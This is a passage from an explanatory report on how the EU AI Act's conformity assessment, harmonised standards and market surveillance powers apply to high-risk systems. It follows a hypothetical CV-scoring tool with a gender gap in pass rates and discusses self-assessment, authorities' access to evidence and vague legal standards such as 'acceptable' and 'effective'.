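- common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the body examines only the restricted part.

Whether an outsider examines a face recognition system therefore depends more on the state of the standards than on how dangerous the system is. A provider selling in January 2028 might need a notified body even if a competitor launching an identical product two years later does not.

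If a biometric system will be used by the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority checks it instead of a notified body. This keeps sensitive systems away from private testing companies. It also means the authority may later have to find fault with a system it approved.

Products under Section A of Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For example, the notified body that examines tumour-detection software under medical devices law will also examine the software's training data, tests and risk management, with the same access to data and models as under Annex VII. If a product also falls under a use in Annex III, the sector's procedure still applies.

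AI in these products is high-risk only if the sector's law requires a third-party assessment, yet some of those laws let manufacturers skip that assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The amendment's recitals clarify that manufacturers keep this option, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. So once enough standards exist, some high-risk products will also reach the market with only the manufacturer's own assessment.

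The Commission is responsible for assessing systems that fall under the AI Office's exclusive competence and need a third-party assessment. It must entrust the work to a notified body, and the provider pays. The most likely example is a face recognition system sold by a company that built it on its own general-purpose model.

A market surveillance authority can also let a system onto its national market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the technical requirements. In an urgent case, the police can start using a system without this authorisation, as long as they request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

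### What a harmonised standard gives a provider

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider can point to the clause it followed instead of arguing from scratch that its data are "sufficiently representative". An authority that disagrees must show that the system doesn't meet the requirements even though the provider followed the standard, or that the standard itself falls short of them.

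According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gets this effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Until then, a published standard is only guidance. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write and publish the standard, and the Commission cites it if a review finds that it accurately reflects the Act.

Standards also affect what a supervisor can read later. Under Annex IV, a provider that applied harmonised standards lists them in its technical documentation, while one that applied none must describe its own solutions in detail. Both must record their key design choices, but the documentation from a provider that applied no harmonised standards may well be more informative.

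Under one of the presumptions in Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting where customers will use it counts as meeting the Act's requirement on local and contextual fit. If the German company trained its tool only on German hiring records, it could hardly rely on this presumption for its customers in Spain.

### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

The standards are well behind schedule. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then made a new request with a deadline of August 2026.

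The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for any organisation that provides AI systems, whatever the sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. EN 18286 may still be the only harmonised standard for high-risk AI. The cybersecurity standard, for example, was still under consultation in mid-2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

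It is unclear whether EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity. Article 40 grants the presumption for the technical requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's standardisation request refers to Articles 9 to 15, which are in that section. EN 18286 concerns quality management, which is covered by Article 17 in Section 3. But the 2026 amendment added a sentence to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections, so the legislature may have assumed that the presumption extends to Section 3.

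The standard covers how a company organises its work. A provider could follow it closely and still choose training data that disadvantage older applicants, if its reviewers saw nothing wrong with the data. For the German company, the standards on data, risk management and accuracy matter far more.

Further delay would hurt biometric providers most, because all of them will need a notified body if no standards or common specifications for the technical requirements are ready by December 2027.

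### How many notified bodies there are

Member states report each notified body to the Commission, which lists them in its public NANDO database. Probably very few have been designated under the AI Act so far. A country needs a notifying authority before it can designate a body, and many member states have been slow to name one. The codes that define which types of AI a body may assess became law only on 27 July 2026. Three biometric codes cover remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, and separate codes cover the underlying technology, such as image or text processing. A body designated for one type of system can't automatically assess another.

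For products, the amendment relies on notified bodies that already exist under sectoral laws. These bodies can also assess compliance with the AI Act's requirements, provided their independence and competence have been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The recitals describe this arrangement as a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. On a literal reading, it would expire six months before any manufacturer must have the assessment, because the high-risk duties for products start on 2 August 2028. But Article 43 sets only a deadline for applying, so a body with a pending application could argue that it may continue. Manufacturers who want certainty will probably choose a body that is already designated.

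### The case for self-assessment, and the main objection

The practical case for internal control is strong at present. If every provider of hiring, credit or exam software needed a certificate in December 2027, most would probably find no notified body free to examine them. Outside assessment also costs money and slows changes. A provider that finds a bias in its tool can correct it the same week under internal control, but might have to wait for approval if a notified body were involved.

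Providers also know their systems better than any outside assessor. They know which data they rejected and which versions failed, while even a notified body starts from technical documentation the provider wrote. The declaration of conformity makes the provider responsible for compliance, so it can't shift the blame to a certifier. Certifiers have also failed badly in other industries.

The main objection to self-assessment is that the company that makes a design choice also certifies it. The people who decided to train the CV tool on past hiring decisions may also review the file and approve that decision. Self-assessment works reasonably well for a toy because anyone can later measure how much lead is in the paint. When a requirement uses a term like "sufficiently representative", the provider also chooses the test, and it has a commercial interest in choosing one that its product passes.

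*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how this incentive works. A vendor chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of openness. They then decide how closely to monitor it, but monitoring does little for them if switching vendors is expensive. The regulator can penalise harm only when there is evidence.

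In this model, the vendor meets only the visible minimum, because extra openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. It reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. In the worked example, the best level of effort for society is 0.60, which would eliminate the risk of harm. With customers locked in and no independent audits, the vendor chooses 0.23, leaving a 37% chance of harm. Easier switching raises its effort to 0.33 and lowers the chance of harm to 27%. Adding strong independent audits raises its effort to 0.60.

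The researchers chose the parameters behind these numbers for illustration, so the numbers don't measure the size of the problem in Europe. The model also treats openness and harm reduction as separate expenses. Under the AI Act they overlap, because a provider that has to test for bias and record the results may find a problem it would otherwise have missed. The model's central assumption still fits internal control well, because the provider holds most of the evidence.

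The model supports independent checking in general, and it matters little whether the checks happen before or after the sale. An authority that regularly inspected hiring tools on the market could have the same effect as a notified body. Self-assessment therefore seems defensible for now, but only if authorities carry out such inspections.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can change the rule without a new law and require notified bodies to check systems in the other seven areas of Annex III. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. An early extension is unlikely, because there can be no evidence on how well internal control works until the duties have applied for a while, and notified bodies seem to lack capacity.

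### Who settles the value questions in a standard

Harmonised standards could limit a provider's freedom to choose its own criteria. Someone else then has to choose them, and many of the choices are not purely technical. A standard on bias might have to settle which groups a provider must test for, or how large a gap between men's and women's scores to allow. The EU's legislature left these questions open, and a committee of private standards organisations is now working on the answers. Burnat and Davidson cite legal scholarship that describes these bodies as influenced by vendors. A large software company can pay staff to attend years of drafting meetings, which few groups representing job applicants could afford.

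The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the development of AI standards is and about the Commission's own part in it. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

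The Commission told the Ombudsman that it reviews every harmonised standard before citing it, so a public institution makes the final decision. The drafting committee also has a task group on inclusiveness. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), distributed by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), is part of this effort to bring in more participants. A provider that dislikes a standard can meet the law's requirements in another way.

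The rush to finish the standards has weakened the reply about participation. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft that does well in its public consultation can skip the final formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the consultation stays open to all national members and stakeholders. But when a draft skips the vote, comments from the consultation go into the next version of the standard, not the current one. A trade union could point out a flaw in a draft on hiring data, and the draft could still be published unchanged. If the Commission then cited it, providers could rely on the flawed version until a new one replaced it.

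As another safeguard against weak standards, the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself, for example when the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Under Article 41, however, it can do so only if it has not cited a standard covering the same requirements and does not expect to within a reasonable period. The Commission therefore has to spot a weakness on fundamental rights before it cites the standard, while providers are pressing it to cite standards quickly.

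### The CV tool's route to market

The German company begins its assessment in autumn 2027, a few months before the launch. It first checks its quality management system, probably against EN 18286, and then the technical documentation.

Suppose the company's tests show that 30% of male applicants score above the cut-off but only 24% of female applicants do. Unless a standard on bias has been published by then, the company has no rule for judging whether this gap is too large. The reviewer could send the tool back to the engineers, or accept the explanation that the men in the test data had more experience and record the remaining risk as acceptable. The declaration of conformity would read the same in both cases.

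By the time the tool goes on sale, the company has produced these documents:

| Document | What it contains | Who reads it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management procedures | How the company controls design, data and testing, and who is responsible | The company's own staff |
| Technical documentation | Design choices and reasons, data, signed test reports, risk management, plan for monitoring after sale | The company's own staff |
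| Records on sensitive data, if it used any to test for bias | Why other data would not have been enough | The company's own staff |
| Instructions for use | Purpose, accuracy, known weaknesses, human oversight | Employers considering the tool, and anyone who opens the database |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the tool complies with the AI Act and with data protection law | Anyone who opens the database |
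| Database entry | Provider, purpose, a basic description of the data used and the operating logic, countries of sale | Anyone who opens the database |

The 24% and 30% figures are in the technical documentation. They might also appear in the instructions, which must report performance for particular groups where appropriate, but the company is the first to decide whether that is appropriate here.

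The company then translates the declaration for the countries where it will sell, adds a digital CE marking to the tool's interface and registers the tool. Article 49 sets no waiting period between registration and sale, so the company could sign its first customer the same day. The Bundesnetzagentur would see the test results only if it asked for them.

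## How authorities find problems and obtain evidence

Before an authority asks for the German company's test results, it needs a reason to pick this company over others, and the CV tool gives it few. The tool passes 24% of women and 30% of men, but a woman who falls below the cut-off gets the same rejection email as a man. She can't see her score, the cut-off or anyone else's result.

An authority might hear of the problem through several channels in the Act. There is no record yet of how well they work for hiring tools, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

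### The EU database

Once the duties apply, an official at the Bundesnetzagentur can search the EU database for recruitment tools on sale in Germany. The German company's entry has to describe the tool's data in basic terms, so the official would learn that the tool was trained on past hiring decisions. Such data is a well-known source of bias, which would be enough reason to ask for the company's bias tests. But the company writes the entry itself and does not have to include test results. A competitor's tool that is exempt because it went on sale in November 2027 does not have to be in the database.

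The Commission's 2025 proposal would have removed the requirement for providers to register systems in the database if they classify them as not high-risk under Article 6(3). EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, a statement from a network of digital rights groups, cites the Commission's estimate that this would save each company about €100. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the change. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they warned that it would slow authorities down and tempt providers to claim the exemption without proper analysis. The final law kept the registration requirement but requires less information in each entry, and Article 80(8) lets authorities use the database to choose which of these systems to check.

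### Serious-incident reports

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the authority of the member state where it happened. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The system may have caused the harm directly or indirectly. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within these limits:

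| Incident | Latest report, counted from when the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states) | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the system, but it must inform the authorities before changing anything that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national fundamental-rights bodies. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices and providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU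 laws report only fundamental-rights incidents. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home state.

These rules suit failures that lead to a visible event. If software that sorts emergency calls by urgency ranks a house fire too low and someone dies, people will ask why. A biased ranking of job applicants produces no such event. Unlawful discrimination in hiring would count as a serious incident on a plain reading, but the German company would first have to conclude that its tool discriminates unlawfully, shortly after recording the same gap between women and men as an acceptable risk. Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance after sale, which makes it harder to remain unaware of the problem. But the company writes the monitoring plan, and it may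 track overall accuracy more closely than differences between women and men.

In Burnat and Davidson's model of vendors' incentives, incident reporting adds evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor opening its system to inspection. The pressure it puts on vendors is the size of the sanction multiplied by the share of harm that the reports cover, and they cover almost none of the harm that nobody recognises as an incident.

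### Complaints

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. The European Commission expects complaints to be an "essential contribution" to enforcement. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, requires authorities to have a procedure for following up complaints (European Union, 2024). Neither law sets a deadline for an answer or gives the complainant a right to a decision.

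A rejected applicant will rarely have much to put in a complaint. The employer must tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. If the decision significantly affects her, she can also ask the employer under Article 86 to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the explanation concerns only her case, she might learn that the tool ranked her low for lack of recent experience, but not that it ranks women low more often than men.

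Organisations can do better. For example, a trade union could send an employer pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the replies. The authority can use the results, since Regulation 2019/1020 lets it use any information as evidence, whatever the format. But such a test can detect only bias related to what differs between the CVs. If the employer's tool ignored names but marked people down for career breaks, which more women than men have taken, the two CVs in each pair would get the same score.

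### Employers, insiders and other authorities

An employer with reason to think that the tool presents a risk must stop using it and tell both the provider and the authority. But an employer sees only its own applicants, who may be too few to reveal discrimination. If 50 men and 50 women applied for a job, the tool would on average pass 15 men and 12 women, a difference that could easily arise by chance. At the same rates, it would pass 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,400 of 10,000 women, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The tool also imitates employers' past decisions, so its shortlists will look sensible to the recruiters who made those decisions. An employer that does find discrimination may have to reveal its own in order to report it.

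People inside the German company are much better placed. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive to infringements of the AI Act. The directive protects workers from retaliation and lets them report to an authority without first raising the matter internally. An engineer who has seen the 24% figure, or a fairer version that the company rejected, could report it. But nobody will report the gap if the company never compared women with men, or if everyone who saw the comparison thought the gap acceptable.

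Other authorities may notice a pattern first. An equality body might receive several complaints about employers that turn out to use the same tool, and a data protection authority might come across the tool while investigating something else. But these bodies also depend mostly on complaints, so they miss the same kinds of problems. Authorities in different member states can use each other's evidence without further formalities, so a test that the Spanish authority runs can support a German case.

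### Sweeps

An authority can also investigate on its own initiative. Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to carry out checks on an adequate scale and to choose their targets by risk. They have to consider possible hazards, the company's activities and past record, any risk profiling by border authorities, and complaints and media reports. Past records and complaints direct checks towards problems that someone has already noticed. Those two factors would give an authority little reason to check a new hiring tool with no complaints against it, although the tool's use in recruitment should count as a hazard.

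A sweep is probably the only way the authority is likely to find the CV tool's figures. It could ask every provider with a recruitment tool in the database for its signed test reports and compare them. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to open a formal evaluation of a risky system under Article 79, but under Article 74(12) it can get access to documentation without meeting that condition, as long as the access is relevant and limited to what it needs for its tasks. The sweep would miss tools that are exempt or unregistered. It would also miss any group of applicants for whom a provider ran no test, unless an official noticed the omission and asked why.

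### From paperwork to inspection

Once an authority has a target, it can use two sets of powers. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires every member state to give its authorities at least the 11 powers it lists. Article 74 of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, adds access rights specific to AI. The table lists the main powers in rough order of intrusiveness.

| Power | Legal basis | Main condition | What it could yield on the CV tool |
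|---|---|---|---|
| Require documents and technical information | Article 14(4)(a) | Relevance to compliance | The file with the 30% and 24% figures |
| Full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data | Article 74(12) | Limited to what is necessary | The hiring records behind the scores |
| Buy samples, if need be under a false identity, then test and reverse-engineer them | Article 14(4)(j) | Proportionality | Scores for the authority's own CVs |
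| Inspect without notice and enter business premises | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Proportionality, and a court's approval where national law requires it | Emails about the cut-off, and rejected versions |
| Obtain source code | Article 74(13) | Necessary, and other checks exhausted or insufficient | How the software turns a CV into a score |

A provider that refuses or misleads the authority risks a fine.

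With access to the data, the authority can recalculate the company's figures. It might find that the company left part-time workers out of its test, or measured the gap for only one kind of job. Where appropriate, the provider must allow access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the authority's software query the data remotely.

The authority could repeat the comparison between women and men, because sex is not in the special category of data that Article 4a covers. Repeating it for ethnic origin may be harder, because the company may already have lawfully deleted the data under Article 4a's deletion rule. If the data still exist, the company could argue that the authority is one of the "other parties" it must keep them from, although that reading would be hard to reconcile with the authority's "full access" to testing data. The records explaining why the company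 needed the data should still exist.

Ordinary data can also disappear, because the ten-year rule for technical documentation doesn't cover the data sets, and providers need to keep automatic logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data. Article 14's minimum list of powers doesn't include this, so a national authority can do the same only if its own country's law allows it.

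Buying the tool avoids some of these problems. An official posing as a small employer could take out a licence, upload a few thousand realistic CVs and compare the scores. The German company would not know which customer was the authority, so it couldn't prepare a better version for the test. Article 74(5) allows authorities to do this remotely, which suits software sold as an online service. The authority can also require a list of other models with the same technical characteristics. This would help it find versions the company tuned for large customers, which might rank people differently.

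Authorities can also conduct unannounced inspections remotely, but on-site visits may yield more. Inspectors might find, for example, an email in which a manager rejects a fairer version of a system because it runs more slowly. Technical documentation would rarely include such an email. Each member state decides whether its authority can enter premises directly, through another public body or only after applying to a court. The AI Office has its own, more detailed inspection rules, which explicitly allow it to question staff.

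If the tool runs on another firm's language model and the national authority can't get the information it needs about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

### Source code and model weights

Under Article 74(13), an authority can request source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements. It must also have exhausted testing, auditing and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. A provider can therefore resist an early request by pointing to a test the authority hasn't run. The Act doesn't specify who decides when the other checks are exhausted. In practice the authority will decide first, and a court may review its decision.

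The Act also leaves unclear whether "source code" includes model weights, the numbers that a model learns from its training data. In a system like the CV tool, the weights determine most of the score. An authority could see from the code that programmers wrote that the tool reads employment dates and removes anyone below the cut-off from the recruiter's first screen, but it would need the weights, or tests of the running model, to find out how heavily a two-year career break counts.

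There are at least three ways to read the text:

- "Source code" covers everything that makes the software work, including the weights, so the last-resort conditions apply to both.
- Weights are not source code, so the authority can demand them under the broader power in Article 14(4)(a), which covers technical data and embedded software.
- Weights are not source code, and because the AI Act lists what authorities may see without mentioning them, the authority has no right to them.

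The Act's wording elsewhere suggests that weights and source code are different things. Annex VII expressly mentions the trained model and its parameters when it sets out what notified bodies can see, so the legislature could have named weights in Article 74(13) but did not. This counts against the first reading but doesn't decide between the other two. The third would give a market surveillance authority less access than a private certifier, which the legislature seems unlikely to have wanted. The second would let an authority get the weights more easily than the code, although providers guard both closely. No court has ruled on the question. A cautious authority will probably meet the conditions of Article 74(13) before it asks for weights, since the provider would then have few grounds to object.

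How much an authority needs access to a system's internals depends on the system. If a system scores CVs, an authority that can submit thousands of them can measure a gap between women's and men's scores without access to the weights. Larger models are harder to test from outside. Burnat and Davidson cite 2024 research by Casper and colleagues, which found that API access alone was not enough for a rigorous audit of the most advanced systems and that auditors also needed the weights, the training data and the evaluation logs.

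Reverse engineering may let an authority avoid the conditions. If the German company installs its tool on customers' own computers, any copy the authority buys contains the weights, and Article 14 allows the authority to take that copy apart. If the tool runs on the company's servers, the authority has no copy to take apart and can only study the tool's answers. A provider could object that reverse engineering evades the limits on source code. The recitals of the 2026 amendment forbid the AI Office from using a general power to avoid the limits that the new articles place on a more specific power. They contain no such rule for national authorities, but a court might well apply the same reasoning to those authorities.

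### Fundamental-rights bodies and the new Article 77

Equality bodies, human rights institutions and data protection authorities often understand discrimination better than a network regulator. Article 77 gives them access to documents that providers create or maintain under the Act. The original version didn't specify whom they had to ask, and they read it as letting them write to the provider directly. Under the amended text of the European Parliament and Council, they send the request to the market surveillance authority. That authority must grant access without undue delay, where necessary after getting the material from the provider or deployer.

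The amendment also extended the right beyond documentation to "information" and removed its restriction to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The bodies receive the material electronically, in accessible language and in a machine-readable format.

Suppose the Spanish equality body suspects that the CV tool discriminates. It asks the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, for the bias tests, and AESIA obtains them from the German company. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can make a reasoned request for testing. AESIA must then organise the test within a reasonable time and with the equality body's "close involvement". The equality body has no power under the AI Act to run the test itself.

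The meaning of close involvement was already disputed before the amendment. *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), by the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), comments on a draft guidance note that a subgroup of the European AI Board was due to discuss in December 2025. It says the draft described close involvement as consultation on the test plan, a contact point during the test and access to the results. IHREC wanted a role at every stage. It also argued that documents should count as insufficient, and so justify a test, whenever they lack information such as error rates for protected groups. This rule would be useful for the CV tool, because a provider could not avoid a test by failing to measure the gap.

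The recitals of the amendment describe the new route as a clarification that strengthens cooperation, with a duty on both sides to assist each other. There is also a practical case for it, since Ireland alone has nine of these bodies, and nine separate requests for the same file would burden a provider without producing better evidence. IHREC itself warned of duplicate requests and suggested a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, though it wanted the bodies to keep their direct access.

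IHREC mainly objects that the market surveillance authority becomes a gatekeeper, which may be slow or short of staff, or may pass on only part of what it receives. Two European networks, Equinet for equality bodies and ENNHRI for human rights institutions, made the same objection in a March 2026 statement. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent that statement to the Dutch senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks also argued that making equality bodies go through another authority might conflict with EU Directive 2024/1499, which requires member states to give these bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish discrimination. The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* also criticises the loss of direct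 access.

The EDPB and EDPS (2026) backed simplification as long as it did not lower the protection of fundamental rights, and they supported a central contact point, according to *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. But they wanted the market surveillance authority to only pass requests on, without assessing them, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026).

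The final law only partly addresses these objections. An equality body with strong powers under national law keeps them and so loses little, but one without such powers now depends on the market surveillance authority. Article 77 grants access only where it is "necessary" for the body's mandate, and doesn't specify who decides that. AESIA could read this as permission to refuse a request it considers too broad, which is what the EDPB and EDPS wanted to prevent. The article also doesn't define "undue delay" in days, although many countries give rejected applicants only a few months to bring a discrimination claim.

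### Confidentiality

A provider can't refuse a valid request on the ground that the material is a trade secret. Article 78 protects the secret after the provider hands it over, by requiring everyone involved in applying the Act to keep business secrets and source code confidential, secure the data they receive, and delete it once they no longer need it. The fundamental-rights bodies have the same duty of confidentiality.

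Article 78 also requires authorities to request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and exercising their powers. This phrase is narrower than the "full access" of Article 74(12), and providers will probably quote it. The German company might offer a sample of its training data and argue that the authority doesn't need the rest. The authority could rightly reply that it can't tell whether the sample is representative without seeing what the company left out.

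Confidentiality disadvantages the people affected. If a rejected applicant's complaint leads AESIA to the 24% figure, the AI Act gives her no right to see it. The equality body can see it but may not be free to use it in her court case. IHREC suggested asking courts for directions in such disputes. Exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive still apply, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

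When police, immigration or asylum authorities are the provider of a biometric, law enforcement or migration system, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The supervisor can consult it or obtain a copy immediately, but only its staff with the right security clearance may read it.

### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to a Canadian company that sells a rival CV tool in Germany just as it does to the German company. It applies even if the Canadian company sells nothing in the EU, as long as the tool's output is used there. Gathering evidence from the Canadian company is harder, because German officials can't inspect an office in Toronto.

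The Act deals with providers outside the EU mainly through the authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that the provider appoints in writing before it sells a high-risk system there. The representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years and answer the authority's reasoned requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authority why. But the provider chooses and pays the representative, which will usually hold the documentation but not the training data or code. To get those, the authority needs the provider's cooperation or remote access. The authority can also buy the tool and test it from Germany, and examine the German employers that use it.

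For many ordinary products, Regulation 2019/1020 requires a company based in the EU to be responsible for the product. In May 2024, a month before the AI Act was adopted, the list of laws covered by that rule did not include the Act. The Act itself requires providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative. If the Canadian company decides that its tool is not high-risk because it only prepares applications for a human reader, it needs no representative for the tool. The authority would then have to start with the database entry, if there is one, or use its power to find out who owns the company's website.

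## Whether an authority can judge a provider's design choices

If the Bundesnetzagentur obtains the German company's technical documentation, its training data and a working copy of the CV tool, it can see that the company trained the tool on past hiring decisions, chose a cut-off and accepted a gap between women and men. It may still be unable to show that any of these choices broke the law.

An authority can act against a design choice only if it can see the choice, test its effects and identify a rule that the choice breaks. The table shows whether an authority can do each of these for five choices in the CV tool.

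| Design choice | Can the authority see it? | Can it test the effects? | Does the law settle whether it was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: predict whom employers hired | Yes, the company must state it in the documentation | Partly, because it needs separate evidence of who did the job well | No |
| Training data: past hiring decisions | Yes, through access to the data | Yes, by comparing results between groups | Partly: the data must be "sufficiently representative" |
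| Cut-off: the score below which recruiters don't see an applicant | Yes | Yes, by rerunning the tool with other cut-offs | No |
| Bias tests: which groups the company compared, and how | Yes, in the test reports | Yes, if data on the other groups exist | Partly: the company must look for bias, but the Act names no measure |
| Oversight: how recruiters reach the full list | Yes, by using the tool | Yes, but only by watching recruiters work | Partly: oversight must be "effective" |

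The authority will usually find the third question harder to answer than the first two. This is a prediction from the wording of the Act, since no authority can bring such a case before December 2027. If the tool runs on another firm's language model, that firm also made some of the choices, and the AI Office supervises that firm.

### "Acceptable", "appropriate" and "effective"

Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page in its online edition of the amended Act, shows that this requirement applies to each hazard and to the system as a whole. The quoted sentence doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

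On a procedural reading, the provider must make a judgement and record it, so the German company would comply by signing a paragraph that accepts the gap between women and men. On an objective reading, an authority can ask whether a reasonable provider would have accepted the risk. The objective reading seems better, because under the procedural one a provider could make almost any risk lawful by accepting it. No court has decided which reading is correct. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on proportionality in the Act, calls for further guidance.

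An authority has stronger grounds under another part of Article 9, which requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". If the company's own engineers built a version with half the gap and nearly the same accuracy, the authority can cite that version as proof that a smaller gap was feasible. The company would reply that Article 9 also calls for an "appropriate balance" between the requirements, and that accuracy is one of them.

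The rule that providers must set their metrics and thresholds before testing also helps the authority. Suppose the test reports show that a provider first allowed a gap of four percentage points, measured six and then raised the limit to seven. The authority could object to the raised limit without deciding what gap is fair.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain why a declared figure does little to show that a system is accurate enough. They start with an app that had a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population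 that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. Similarly, if five in 100 job applicants are suitable, a hiring tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a model is accurate enough:

- **The metric.** Plain accuracy treats a good applicant whom the tool rejects and a poor one whom it passes as equally bad errors. *Precision* is the share of passed applicants who are suitable, and *recall* is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool passes.
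- **The balance between metrics.** A provider can merge precision and recall into a single number, the F-score, with a setting that favours one over the other. The effect of that setting is not proportional, so an outsider who sees only the final score will struggle to work out what the provider prioritised.
- **The test data.** A provider can make its test data match the real population by sex and, separately, by age, and still have too few older women to notice that the tool fails them.
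- **The threshold.** A provider might require the tool to match a human, but then it has to choose between an average recruiter and the best one. The answer also depends on the job: a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists needs to be better than one that only supports general practitioners.

In April 2026, Nannini, Smith and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that settled what "appropriate" means (*AI Agents under EU Law*, 2026). They expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to set out how providers should select, measure and document metrics, but to leave the value judgements to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies. They report that the separate standard on bias was still a working draft in early 2026.

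Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also argue that the requirement has to be open-ended, because no single threshold could suit every high-risk use. One minimum accuracy for both exam marking and tumour detection would make no sense, but the argument is weaker within any one use. A regulator could set a minimum recall for CV-ranking tools, or at least require every provider of them to report the same metric.

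Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the provider must enable them to do so, for example by letting them override the output, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". An official can quickly check whether the CV tool has an override button, but can't tell from the button whether recruiters ever disagree with the ranking.

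In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that a regulator sees only procedure, such as who was assigned to oversee the system and what training they had, and that procedure is a poor sign of whether those people can actually override it. He cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% came from automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's answer. The experiment was small and covered only one diagnosis. Bauer also runs a compliance firm, and his paper is about contracts in which providers would pay when things go wrong.

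He is probably too pessimistic about regulators. With an employer's cooperation, an authority could place 20 strong applications below the cut-off and count how many the recruiters retrieve. But the Act doesn't specify how many they would have to find. Article 14 is precise only about remote biometric identification. For most such systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and an official can simply check whether the system makes that possible.

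### Telling a gap from chance

An authority has to show that a gap exists before it can argue over whether the gap is acceptable. Suppose one customer of the German company uses a strict cut-off, and the tool passes 20% of applicants under fifty and 15% of those over fifty.

The usual check compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce. If *p* is the pass rate of both groups together and *n* is the number of applicants in each group, then

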